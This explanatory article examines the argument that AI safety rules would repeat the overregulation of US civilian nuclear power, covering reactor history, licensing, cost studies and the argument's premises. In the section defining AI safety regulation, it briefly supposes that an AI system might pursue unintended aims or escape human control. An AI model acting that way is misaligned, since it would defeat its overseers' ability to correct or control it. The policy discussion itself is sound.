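# Stalled nuclear power as an argument against AI safety regulation

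## Civilian nuclear power and AI safety rules: the background

The nuclear analogy is the argument that AI safety regulation would repeat the overregulation of civilian nuclear power. Its proponents say the United States had a useful and fairly safe source of electricity, nearly regulated it out of existence because of exaggerated fear, and is now about to do the same to artificial intelligence. The argument relies on the history of American reactors since the 1950s and on the phrase "AI safety regulation", which people use for anything from a published document to an outright ban.

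### American reactors since 1954

A nuclear power plant splits uranium atoms to heat water, and the steam drives a turbine. Congress made a commercial industry possible with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency already in charge of nuclear weapons, the job of both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over as regulator, writes in *Our History* that the AEC wanted rules that would protect the public without holding back a young industry. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics thought the rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment.

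Utilities were slow to buy at first. Reactors were running over budget and coal was cheap, so in 1962 the AEC offered a new round of subsidies, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, a magazine history of the industry, and a few orders followed. Then came the boom: 20 reactors in 1966, 29 in 1967, and after a lull a record 42 in 1973. It ended fast. Buyers ordered 28 reactors in 1974, four in 1975, two in 1978, and none in the quarter-century after that. These counts come from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. Grouped into periods, the figures in the EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2003* look like this:

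| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Operable at end of period | Share of US electricity in final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1964 | 22 | 0 | 13 | 0.3% |
| 1965–1974 | 224 | 16 | 55 | 6.1% |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 70 | 12.5% |
| 1979–1990 | 0 | 68 | 112 | 19.0% |
| 1991–2003 | 0 | 3 | 104 | 19.8% |

Of the 259 reactors ordered, 132 got a licence to run at full power. Buyers cancelled 124, and work on the remaining three had stopped indefinitely. The EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2011* lists 177 construction permits, the last two from 1979, so most of the cancelled reactors, 82 in all, never got a permit. Buyers cancelled the other 42 after the permits had been issued, in some cases after years of construction.

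By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not both promote the technology and regulate it, as the AEC did. Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy, record that on 11 October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC, and that the NRC opened on 19 January 1975. The NRC took over regulation, and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

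The dates alone do not identify what caused the collapse in reactor orders. Orders fell from 28 to four in the NRC's first year, which could suggest that the regulator was to blame, but buyers had already cancelled 16 reactors under the AEC. The collapse also came four years before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979.

New reactor construction stalled, but output kept growing for decades, at first because utilities were still finishing reactors from the boom, and later because they ran their reactors closer to full capacity. The capacity factor, a plant's actual output as a share of its maximum possible output, averaged 56 percent in 1980 and 88 percent in 2003. As a result, 104 reactors in 2003 produced about a third more electricity than 112 had in 1990.

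A second wave of interest brought 18 licence applications between 2007 and 2009 and led to two finished reactors, Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Unit 4, the newest reactor in the country, began commercial operation in April 2024. According to EIA's *Nuclear explained U.S. nuclear industry*, the United States had 94 operating reactors in March 2026, with an average age of about 44 years, and nuclear power supplied 17 percent of the country's electricity in 2025. Most of the operating reactors therefore came out of the 1965–1974 boom.

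### How a reactor got its licence

Third Way, a Washington think tank, estimates that 98 percent of the plants now operating went through the original two-step licensing process. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes that process in detail.

A company first needed a construction permit, without which it could do only some early site work. It submitted an assessment of the environmental effects and a safety analysis report covering the design, the site and how the plant would behave in hypothetical accidents. The agency's staff checked the design against the regulations, and an independent panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviewed the application. From 1970, the staff also had to write an environmental impact statement, starting with a draft on which other agencies and the public could comment. The law then required a public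 hearing before a board of one lawyer and two technical experts. Members of the public could submit statements or petition to join the case as full parties.

With a permit to build, the company still needed an operating licence to run the plant. To get one, it had to file a final safety report on the finished design. The staff and the advisory committee reviewed the plant again, and anyone whose interests the licence might affect could ask for another hearing.

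Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, Lochbaum (2014) notes in the post *Nuclear Licensing* that each licensing step was a legal process in which a plant's opponents could take part. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, describes the worry that a company could spend its money on construction and then fail to get the operating licence.

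In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence to meet that worry. A single decision gives the company permission to build the plant and, on conditions, to operate it, and the licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. A late hearing is still possible, but only on whether the plant meets the licence's criteria. The NRC's review can take up to five years and construction five years or more. The agency has been loosening the procedure further. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), in force since May, gives it more freedom in how it conducts the compulsory hearings. In July the agency proposed a wider overhaul of licensing, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

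### Terms from the nuclear dispute

Economists usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in a single night and no interest built up during construction. Suppose a company spends $6 billion in equal yearly sums, borrowing at 7 percent. It owes about $6.9 billion if construction takes five years and about $8.3 billion if it takes ten, but the overnight cost is $6 billion in both cases. Leaving out the interest that delay adds matters a good deal when people blame regulators for the delay.

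A backfit is a design change that the regulator requires of a plant it has already licensed, whether the plant is running or still under construction. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, checking for air leaks with a lit candle, set fire to a cable seal. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor, according to the NRC, which then wrote new fire-protection rules. Rerouting or shielding cables at an existing plant to comply with those rules was a backfit. Changing something already built costs far more than changing a drawing, so backfits often come up in arguments about why reactors became expensive.

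The linear no-threshold model, or LNT, assumes that the added cancer risk from radiation is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero, so that no dose is entirely safe. If a dose of 100 units gives one person in a hundred cancer, then under LNT a dose of one unit gives one person in 10,000 cancer, and a million people who each receive one unit will develop 100 extra cases. Nobody could pick out those 100 among the hundreds of thousands of cancers that a million people develop anyway. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, says this problem becomes serious at doses below a few hundred millirem, roughly what an American receives from natural sources in a year. At such doses, the model's risk estimates are extrapolated from higher doses.

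Regulators also based the ALARA rule, short for "as low as reasonably achievable", on LNT. It requires plants to keep reducing radiation doses even below the legal limit. A plant whose workers receive a tenth of that limit may still have to add shielding if it can do so at reasonable cost. Critics of ALARA object that deciding what cost is reasonable is a matter of judgement.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its regulations, calling the current standards too subjective and too cautious about very low doses. McDermott (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, that the dose limits would stay. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that little would change at the existing large plants and that companies designing smaller reactors could move faster. In a draft analysis, the agency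 estimates that the whole proposal would save industry about $9.5 million a year. That is small compared with the price of one reactor, though the analysts did not try to quantify every benefit.

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow, or in stricter versions require, a government to restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. A government applies the principle when it keeps a new pesticide off the market until the maker shows that the product is safe. ALARA is similar because it requires operators to reduce radiation doses even when the doses are too low for anyone to measure the harm.

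### What AI safety regulation covers

AI safety regulation means rules that aim to keep frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, from causing severe harm. The term does not cover rules on privacy, copyright or discrimination. People could use frontier AI to make biological weapons or attack the computer networks that run hospitals and power grids. An AI system could also pursue aims its developers never intended, and some researchers think a sufficiently capable one could escape human control and kill everyone.

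Proposals differ mainly in how much power they give the state before any harm has occurred. The lightest ones, which already exist as law in some places, require disclosure. A developer must publish a safety framework that says which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them, and must report serious incidents to the authorities within a fixed time. The developer largely writes its own standards and can release a model as soon as it is ready, without official approval, but it risks a penalty if it breaks its published promises or hides an incident.

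Outside audits go further, because the public no longer has to take the developer's word. An independent firm or a public body checks whether the developer follows its framework, or tests the models itself. The burden on the developer depends on what happens after a bad report. If the developer faces only publicity or a fine, it keeps the final say over its model, but an audit it must pass before release is in effect a licence.

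Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it trains a model above a certain size, before it releases one, or both. Size usually means the computing power used in training, which officials can know beforehand, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. This is where the parallel with reactors is closest, since permission to train corresponds to the construction permit and permission to release corresponds to the operating licence. The financial risks are similar too, because a developer could spend a fortune on training and then fail to get permission to release the model, and the model earns nothing while an agency reviews it.

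The strictest proposals are for a pause or an indefinite ban. A pause forbids developers to train or release models beyond some level of capability until a set date, or until they meet a condition such as demonstrating a reliable way to keep the models under control. Congress never banned power reactors, and the NRC issued 47 full-power operating licences during the 1980s, after utilities had stopped ordering new reactors. The nuclear analogy is therefore about how licensing and its requirements can affect an industry that remains legal.

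## The argument, its premises and who makes it

### Aaronson and Andreessen

In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on AI safety at the company and kept hearing from people who thought it was risking humanity's future. Some wanted OpenAI to stop improving its language models or take them away from the public. In a blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson replied with the example of the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, which he said he thinks about constantly. They worried about weapons proliferation, meltdowns and radioactive waste, and he wrote that they "felt absolutely sure that they were doing the right thing". He called their certainty "as misplaced as it's possible to be", because by tying reactors up in bureaucracy and driving up their cost, they made the world burn more fossil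 fuel and so helped to bring about climate change.

Aaronson also says the cost went up because activists worked on the principle that if nuclear power was cheap enough to compete, it was not yet safe enough. A regulator who followed that principle would use up every saving engineers found on another safety requirement, so reactors would never become cheaper than coal.

Aaronson draws a narrower conclusion than people often take from the passage. He goes on to imagine that warming from fossil fuels turns out to be all that prevents another ice age, so the activists saved civilisation after all. He says this is why he won't accept anyone's detailed forecast about AI, whether it ends in utopia or extinction. That doubt applies equally to anyone certain that AI rules will do harm. He was arguing against the demand to shut the models down, and he draws no conclusion about audits or licences.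 He also advised people to hold off until they knew more, partly because the chatbots of early 2023 had, as far as he knew, killed nobody. The blogger Scott Alexander soon replied that Aaronson was right about nuclear power but that AI was a different kind of bet.

Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI companies. He is also an accelerationist, someone who believes that developers should build AI as fast as possible and that slowing them down causes deaths. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) names the precautionary principle as an enemy and calls it deeply immoral. He writes that it was invented to keep civilian nuclear reactors from spreading, and that this was "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime".

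Much earlier in the text, he writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He never says that AI rules would repeat the nuclear story, so readers have to draw the analogy themselves. A list of names for what he sees as a single campaign against technology connects the AI and nuclear passages. The list includes "existential risk", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle.

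### Who else uses it

James Pethokoukis is a policy writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He introduced his interview with Andreessen, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, by saying he had yet to find a word in the Manifesto that he disagreed with. He was more careful when he compared nuclear power with AI himself. In Pethokoukis and Howell (2024), *Regulating AI*, an interview with the regulation scholar Bronwyn Howell, he remarked that one American reactor had just started up and no others were ready to follow. He said some people would blame regulation for that, and "you can make an argument regulation played a role". He listed nuclear power alongside European privacy law and American housing rules, and asked why, given these examples, people who want AI guardrails show so little humility.

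Howell's own example was the rule that a man with a flag had to walk in front of early cars. The rule was a response to runaway horses, a danger of the older technology, and pedestrians learned from it to watch the man instead of the car. Her complaint, unlike the one about reactors, is that rule-makers who know only past technology may pick the wrong danger, whether or not their rules slow anything down.

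Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, makes the comparison directly in the institute's *Weekend Interview*. He calls nuclear power "the ultimate example" of an industry that overregulation stopped before people could enjoy its benefits, and says Americans have "precautionary-principled" it out of existence. That is an exaggeration, since 94 reactors are still operating, but it is closer to the truth about new construction. He describes proposals to limit the computing power available for AI as a "war on computation" and likens them to the overregulation of nuclear energy.

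On a Cato Institute podcast about AI, the economist John Cochrane gave a longer list of precedents, including the Chinese rulers who burned their ocean-going ships in the 1400s and the European governments that kept out genetically modified food. He said nuclear power "got shut off" for a generation because of vague fears, and that the results were a climate problem and expensive electricity. He suspects that such fears often give cover to somebody who wants protection from competition. Sooran's *Cochrane's Law* quotes an essay in which Cochrane wrote that nuclear power was "regulated to death in the 1970s" over small radiation exposures.

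Andreessen's firm, a16z, makes a related complaint in an essay on its website. *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025) lists nuclear power and AI among the industries that policymakers hold back. McCune says that outdated rules have made new reactors nearly impossible to build, and that AI developers should be free to innovate without permission unless somebody gives a clear reason why they shouldn't. He presents nuclear power and AI as examples of the same pattern, but doesn't use nuclear power's history to predict AI's future.

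Some versions get the history wrong. *The Enemies of Progress*, a polemic in favour of AI, claims that the NRC has "unilaterally banned new nuclear power plants for 50 years". The agency licensed dozens of reactors in the 1980s and later the two new ones at Vogtle. According to The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind*, the nuclear industry "froze" when state governments began to regulate it. A few states did obstruct new plants, and California has refused to approve any since 1976 because there is no permanent way to dispose of their waste. But the licensing and safety rules that most people who use the analogy have in mind were federal.

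*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives one of the fullest statements of the argument, though Winter and Bullock only partly agree with it. In the libertarian view they describe, regulatory barriers made nuclear power too expensive, the country lost a source of cheap and clean energy, and hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution that reactors could have prevented. Their second example of an industry that, in this view, regulators stifled is Europe's technology sector. They write that somebody who believes all this will understandably not want to follow the regulators' lead on AI.

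### The four premises

Most of these writers leave out steps. Written out in full, the nuclear analogy has four premises:

1. *Cause:* regulation stalled nuclear power.
2. *Excess:* the caution cost more than it saved.
3. *Like risk:* AI danger is of the same kind as reactor danger.
4. *Like effect:* AI safety rules would stall AI the same way.

The conclusion is that AI safety regulation would also cost more than it saves.

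The premises that regulation stalled nuclear power and that the regulation was excessive are independent claims about history. If reactors became unaffordable for reasons that had little to do with the rules, such as high interest rates or bad management, the industry's decline is not evidence about regulation. Even if the rules did stop construction, they may have been justified if they also prevented a disaster.

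The economist John Quiggin (2023) attacked the excess premise soon after the Manifesto came out. He pointed out that the world was adding around 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as the total capacity of all its nuclear plants, and that the cost of solar power had plummeted. He thought a techno-optimist should have chosen solar power as the great success story. The comparison somewhat overstates solar's contribution, because a gigawatt of panels produces much less electricity in a year than a gigawatt of reactors. It also has little bearing on the decades before solar power became cheap, when the usual alternative to a reactor was a coal plant. Still, it limits how far into the future anyone can count the losses from reactors that were never built.

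The argument applies its judgment of nuclear caution to AI by assuming like risk, meaning that the dangers of the two technologies are similar in size. That assumption can decide whether a safety rule is worth having. To use invented numbers, suppose a rule leads to 1,000 deaths by delaying a useful technology and makes a disaster one percentage point less likely. If the disaster would kill 10,000 people, the rule saves 100 lives on average, far fewer than are lost to the delay. If it would kill all eight billion people, the same rule saves 80 million lives on average. So a person can believe that nuclear regulation was a terrible mistake and that AI regulation would slow AI just as badly, and still want AI to be regulated.

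Whether AI regulation would have a similar effect depends on the rule. Requiring a company to get a licence before it trains or releases a model could delay the model for years. A duty to publish a safety framework could hardly do that, though the cost of compliance might still matter to a small developer. People who apply the analogy to "AI regulation" in general are therefore making several predictions at once, some much more plausible than others.

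### What people conclude from it

Andreessen wants to abolish the precautionary principle. For that he needs more than the four premises, because one technology can't show that precaution is always a mistake, however badly governments treated it. He argues that the principle would have prevented virtually all progress since people first used fire. That is plausible if the principle forbids anything new until it is proved harmless, but not if it means the mild version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. That version says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures. Rules that cost more than they saved would not be cost-effective, so even a complete disaster in nuclear policy would not refute it.

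Thierer doesn't go as far as Andreessen. He accepts some form of the precautionary principle where the harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Human extinction caused by AI would be irreversible and catastrophic, so the argument with him is over the other conditions. Most people who want strict AI rules don't claim that extinction is highly probable. They think a chance of a few percent is far too high, and Thierer's test doesn't allow precaution against a danger that unlikely.

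A more limited conclusion is that governments shouldn't create an agency to license AI. Cochrane argues for this on the podcast. His host describes proposals that would make developers convince a regulator that a model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must do with the Food and Drug Administration. Cochrane answers that nobody has shown what market failure the agency would correct, and that officials with power over a chatbot's release would use that power to censor what it tells people. He would rather people fixed AI's problems as they came up, which is how aviation became safe.

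The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) uses the history of the AEC and the NRC more specifically, to warn against putting one agency in charge of all AI. It recommends that each industry have its own AI rules, as happened with electricity, where no country set up a single department to write the rules for houses, aeroplanes and toasters. The article also criticises Congress for being too lenient with internet companies in the 1990s, so it is not arguing for deregulation.

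This conclusion requires a more precise version of the cause premise, in which the power to license, or its concentration in one agency, did the damage. The history of reactor orders doesn't fit the claim about concentration very well, because the great boom in orders came under the AEC, which was about as concentrated as an agency can be. Opponents of an AI agency also need the premises of excess, like effect and, in most cases, like risk. If AI could kill everyone, a slow and irritating agency might be worth accepting, unless some other arrangement would work as well. The Spectator article addresses this openly, rejecting a moratorium on AI development "unless we give credence to apocalyptic fears" about superintelligence, which it considers closer to science fiction than to science.

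The mildest conclusion is that governments should regulate lightly for now, because rules are hard to undo. Winter and Bullock hold a view near this one. They want light rules now, while the government builds the ability to do more later. Thierer's recommendations to Congress also fit, although he doesn't use nuclear power to support them. He is one of the most direct users of the nuclear analogy elsewhere, but he is willing to accept a fair amount of federal oversight. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer (2025) asks Congress to block state rules on frontier models and to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, oversee the safety of those models, with more authority and money if necessary. He says that Congress could also consider new transparency requirements or liability rules.

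The argument for light regulation depends on the premises of cause and like effect, plus the claim that rules tend to stay once a government has made them. It doesn't need like risk, and it needs only a weak form of excess, that strict rules might turn out to be a mistake. Someone who fears that AI is far more dangerous than any reactor could therefore accept it, unless the danger is close, because then waiting is no longer the safe choice. The nuclear record offers some support for the claim that rules persist. The NRC proposed to drop ALARA only in July 2026, decades after the rule took effect, though the proposal also shows that a government can move to undo such a rule.

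### Two historical claims in the Manifesto

The precautionary principle came from West Germany, where it was mainly a response to pollution, so Andreessen is wrong to say that people invented it to stop nuclear power. The *Vorsorgeprinzip* became a guide to West German environmental policy in the early 1970s. *Vorsorge* means roughly "taking care in advance". A 1974 federal law on air pollution and noise required operators of industrial plants to take precautions against harmful emissions, so officials no longer had to wait until they could demonstrate a danger. During the 1980s the countries around the North Sea applied the same idea to toxic discharges, and it spread from there into international agreements and into English.

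German nuclear law did use the word *Vorsorge* (precaution) earlier, but as a condition for building reactors. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, an applicant for a reactor licence had to take whatever precautions against damage the current state of science and technology required. The Act also named the promotion of nuclear energy as one of its purposes. In 1978, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in a case about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar that citizens had to put up with the small risk that remained after such precautions.

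The American dates don't fit either. Reactor orders had collapsed by 1975, before the phrase "precautionary principle" was in general use in English. Andreessen could make the weaker claim that American licensing was precautionary in substance, because a company had to prove its plant safe before running it. That claim is true and is enough for the analogy, but it leaves open whether licensing stalled the industry.

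He also writes that in 1973 President Richard Nixon called for "the construction of 1,000 nuclear power plants by the year 2000" under the name Project Independence. Nixon announced the project in a televised address on 7 November 1973, during the Arab oil embargo. His goal was for the country to be able to meet its energy needs without foreign supplies by 1980. He asked the AEC to speed up licensing and construction so that a nuclear plant would take six years to bring into service instead of ten, but he didn't say how many plants should be built. The figure of 1,000 probably comes from the AEC, which was forecasting roughly that many reactors by the end of the century.

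The forecast of a thousand reactors was nearly four times the 259 that American buyers ever ordered, and it came from an agency whose job included promoting the technology. Anyone who uses it as the baseline will greatly overstate the harm done by regulation. Nixon's actual words would have supported Andreessen's argument better, since they show that people were already complaining about slow licensing before the NRC existed.

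### Nuclear weapons, an "IAEA for AI" and reactor engineering

Scholars mostly use other comparisons between AI and nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by the peace researcher Sophia Hatz (2025), reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those works are about weapons and international control.

Hatz sorts them into four areas. Some use the years around the first atomic bomb, when scientists such as Leo Szilard tried to keep fission research secret, to ask how a society should handle a powerful technology that is about to arrive. A large group concerns strategy between rival states. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, and suggest that states could deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable the computing centres involved. A third group concerns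 international institutions, above all an "IAEA for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons, and OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar body for AI in 2023. According to Hatz, most analyses of the idea stress its limits. Software is much harder to inspect than uranium, private companies lead the field, and governments don't agree about the danger the way they did after Hiroshima.

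None of this bears directly on the analogy with nuclear power. If inspectors can't find a hidden AI model, a treaty has a serious problem, but that doesn't show whether licensing would make AI development unaffordable. It is also consistent to accept one comparison and reject another. Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, a discussion at Andreessen's firm, complain that people wrongly equated open-source AI with nuclear risk. The Daily Economy's article is hostile to the regulation of nuclear power but praises governments for having regulated nuclear weapons successfully for three-quarters of a century. Aaronson also keeps the two apart. He accepts heavy restrictions on nuclear weapons because they kill millions of people, which chatbots had not done.

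Reactors are central only in Hatz's last area, domestic safety regulation, where researchers treat nuclear power mainly as a model for AI rules. They study how the NRC oversees plants, how operators report incidents and who pays after an accident. Hatz calls this group "quite optimistic" and doesn't report any of them drawing the lesson that regulation stifled the industry. This may be partly because of how Hatz searched. The example search terms include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", and the review covers journal articles, preprints and policy reports. It leaves out blog posts, manifestos and podcasts, where people usually make the argument about overregulation.

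Critics of nuclear comparisons often object that AI is too different, since it is a general-purpose technology and nuclear weapons are one narrow class of arms. Hatz replies that an analogy between unlike things can still be useful in three ways. It can supply concepts, as deterrence theory does for rivalry over AI. It can widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. For example, proposals for international control of AI look less outlandish beside the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to hand its nuclear monopoly to an international body. It can also provide cautionary lessons. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which it saw as a way of preserving American dominance, so rivals are likely to reject a proposal that locks in one country's lead in AI. Researchers can sometimes learn from the differences too, by working out why a method that succeeded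 with uranium would fail with software.

Hatz also repeats two warnings from the works under review. Ord notes that history doesn't show what would have happened otherwise, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the nuclear case is a sample of one.

The nuclear analogy works as a cautionary lesson when it is used to raise questions. It gives anyone drafting an AI rule good reason to ask who will pay for delays, whether the requirements can grow without limit, and how a later government could repeal them. But anyone who uses it to warn, as Thierer does, that limits on AI would repeat the damage of reactor rules is making a prediction. A prediction requires the two cases to be closely alike in how the rules raise costs and how bad the danger is, and Hatz's defence of loose analogies doesn't extend to predictions.

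## Why American reactor building stopped

Federal officials seldom stopped a reactor by refusing permission, and utilities cancelled dozens of reactors that already had construction permits. So if regulation stalled nuclear power, as the analogy's first premise holds, it did so mostly by making reactors too expensive or too slow to build. Testing this premise requires knowing why reactors became so expensive and whether the expense made utilities stop ordering them.

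### Costs and construction times

The most careful early figures are in the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986), which covers 75 reactors that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977. The agency took costs from the progress reports that utilities had to file, removed interest, and converted them to 1982 prices. The resulting overnight costs measure the land, labour, material and equipment that went into each reactor. Costs in the table are per kilowatt of capacity.

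| Construction began | Reactors | Cost expected at start | Final cost | Months expected at start | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 74 | 112 |

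Over about eight years, the overnight cost rose nearly fourfold and construction time rose from seven and a half years to eleven. The dip in the last row may mean little, because the sample leaves out reactors whose owners didn't expect them to open by the end of 1986, and so misses the slowest projects of those years. Eight reactors in the last two groups were only about 90 percent complete, and their final costs are estimates.

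Utilities badly underestimated what reactors would cost. Reactors begun in 1966–67 cost twice their owners' estimates, and those begun in 1974–75 cost nearly four times the estimates. Even when the 1974–75 reactors were half built, their owners expected to spend $1,132 per kilowatt, less than half the final figure.

In March 1968 the AEC was already reporting that nuclear plant costs had risen by 15 to 20 percent in a year, according to *Nuclear Plant Costs*, a history by the American Nuclear Society, the engineers' professional body. Some of that rise came from higher labour and material costs, which affected every kind of power plant. Manufacturers also sold some of the cheapest early reactors below cost to create a market, so a comparison that starts with those reactors overstates the later increase.

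### How a new rule raised the price

A utility that got a construction permit in 1971 and planned to open its plant in 1976 would have seen the rules change during construction. The number of regulatory guides, in which the agency's staff describe acceptable ways to design and build a plant, rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff made that count, and *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, by the policy scholar Roger Pielke, repeats it. The guides aren't formally binding, but a company that wants to do things another way has to persuade the staff, which also takes time.

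The utility's engineers must then redo their drawings. In the late 1970s, for example, new earthquake requirements replaced simple pipe supports costing a few hundred dollars with shock-absorbing ones costing many thousands. A heavier support may need a stronger wall and may take up space planned for a cable. These changes added to the engineering work. According to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report on nuclear power by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency that served Congress, engineering and field services on a typical plant rose from 1.3 hours of work per kilowatt in 1967 to 9.2 hours in 1980.

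If a change affects a part that workers have already built, they have to tear it out. In 1974, government auditors counted 23 changes at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee that had required builders to tear out and rebuild existing work or add to it. While other crews wait for new drawings, the utility can pay them to stand idle, or lay them off and later pay to hire and train replacements. Workers who keep rebuilding the same thing also tend to get discouraged. Manual labour rose from 3.5 hours per kilowatt for a plant started in 1967 to 21.6 hours for plants due to open in 1982–85.

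Quality assurance adds paperwork, because the builder must be able to prove that each part meets the specification and that qualified people installed it. In one example from OTA, steel supports for a nuclear plant cost two to three times as much as supports of the same quality for an ordinary building. Nearly all of the difference came from quality-control procedures. Builders of nuclear plants had used the ordinary supports until 1975.

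Opponents could also take the agency to court. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the AEC had to fully review each plant's environmental effects itself. The decision affected 88 reactors at various stages, and the AEC issued almost no new licences for about a year and a half while it rewrote its procedures. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* says that people who discuss the long construction times of the 1970s often forget this.

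Opposition at hearings mattered too. In *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), Linda Cohen studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and found that public participation had a major effect on licensing and cost. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, had higher construction costs in places with stronger environmental attitudes and policies. This is consistent with local opponents making reactors more expensive, but it is only a correlation, and the samples are small.

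These delays compound. A plant that takes eleven years to build is exposed to new rules throughout that time, and each one can delay construction further, which leaves time for more rules.

Delay also adds interest. A utility that spends $4 billion in equal yearly sums and borrows at 8 percent owes about $5.1 billion if construction takes six years and about $6.6 billion if it takes twelve.

That example overstates the loss when prices are rising, since the utility repays its loans in dollars that are worth less. With inflation at 6 percent, the real interest rate is about 2 percent. If the $4 billion is in constant dollars, the two totals become roughly $4.2 billion and $4.5 billion. Real interest rates in the 1970s were often lower, and by the EIA's calculation they were negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. They rose sharply after 1981, which raised financing costs for the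 reactors begun in the mid-1970s.

Including interest and price rises during construction, the cost of a reactor rose from about $700 per kilowatt to about $3,100, in 1982 dollars. Three-quarters of the increase was in the overnight cost, which excludes interest and those price rises. Most of the extra money went on labour, materials and equipment. People who say that slow licensing ruined the industry by running up interest are therefore blaming the smaller part of the increase.

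### Studies of regulation's share

Komanoff wrote the most influential of the early studies. He opposed nuclear power and spoke at a huge rally against it in Washington a few weeks after the Three Mile Island accident. His 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation* compared 46 reactors finished between 1971 and 1978 with 116 coal-fired units finished between 1972 and 1977. He removed interest and inflation from the costs and used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much of the remaining variation was associated with each of several factors.

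The cost of building a typical reactor rose from about $430 per kilowatt for one finished in 1971 to about $1,020 for one finished in 1978, in 1982 prices. Coal plants also became more expensive, partly because of new pollution controls, but more slowly. A reactor went from costing 1.05 times as much to build as a coal plant in 1971 to 1.5 times as much in 1978. Because nuclear fuel is cheap, a reactor could cost 20 to 40 percent more to build than a coal plant and still match its lifetime cost, but by 1978 the average reactor exceeded that margin.

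Komanoff (1985), in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, gave the cause as "new and more stringently applied safety requirements" and managers who failed to plan for them. He thought most of the rules were a natural result of the industry's growth. With more reactors running, engineers discovered more defects, and each reactor had to become safer to keep the total risk of an accident from rising. He therefore used the industry's size as a proxy for regulatory pressure in his regression.

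The industry disputed Komanoff's forecasts. In The Christian Science Monitor's *King Coal* in 1981, a spokesman for its trade group said that nuclear construction costs would level off, though he admitted that Komanoff's book described the industry's problems well. Doan Phung, in *Two views of the comparative escalation of nuclear and coal-fired power plant costs*, doubted that Komanoff's model took enough account of politics. The forecast held up fairly well. Komanoff had predicted that reactors finished in the mid-to-late 1980s would cost 1.75 to 2.65 times as much as coal plants, and by 1985 the ratio was between 2.0 and 2.5. Some of the best evidence that regulation caused the stall therefore came from an opponent of nuclear power who thought many of the rules were justified.

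Estimating how much regulation contributed to construction costs requires a measure of regulation. Paik and Schriver (1980) were among the first to study the question, and *Uranium Triangle* (2022) lists them with Komanoff in a debate that has continued since. Some researchers counted and weighted regulations, while others used the size of the industry as a proxy. The EIA tried both and found that neither predicted costs better than the construction start date, because both measures rose over time.

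It therefore used the date construction began as a stand-in for regulation. With other factors held constant, the overnight cost rose by about 9 percent for each year that a utility started later, enough to double it in eight years. That figure reflects the rules in force when construction began, but also what the industry was learning and anything else that changed steadily over the period. Regulation added more than 9 percent a year if builders were learning to work more cheaply, and less if reactors were getting more complicated for other reasons.

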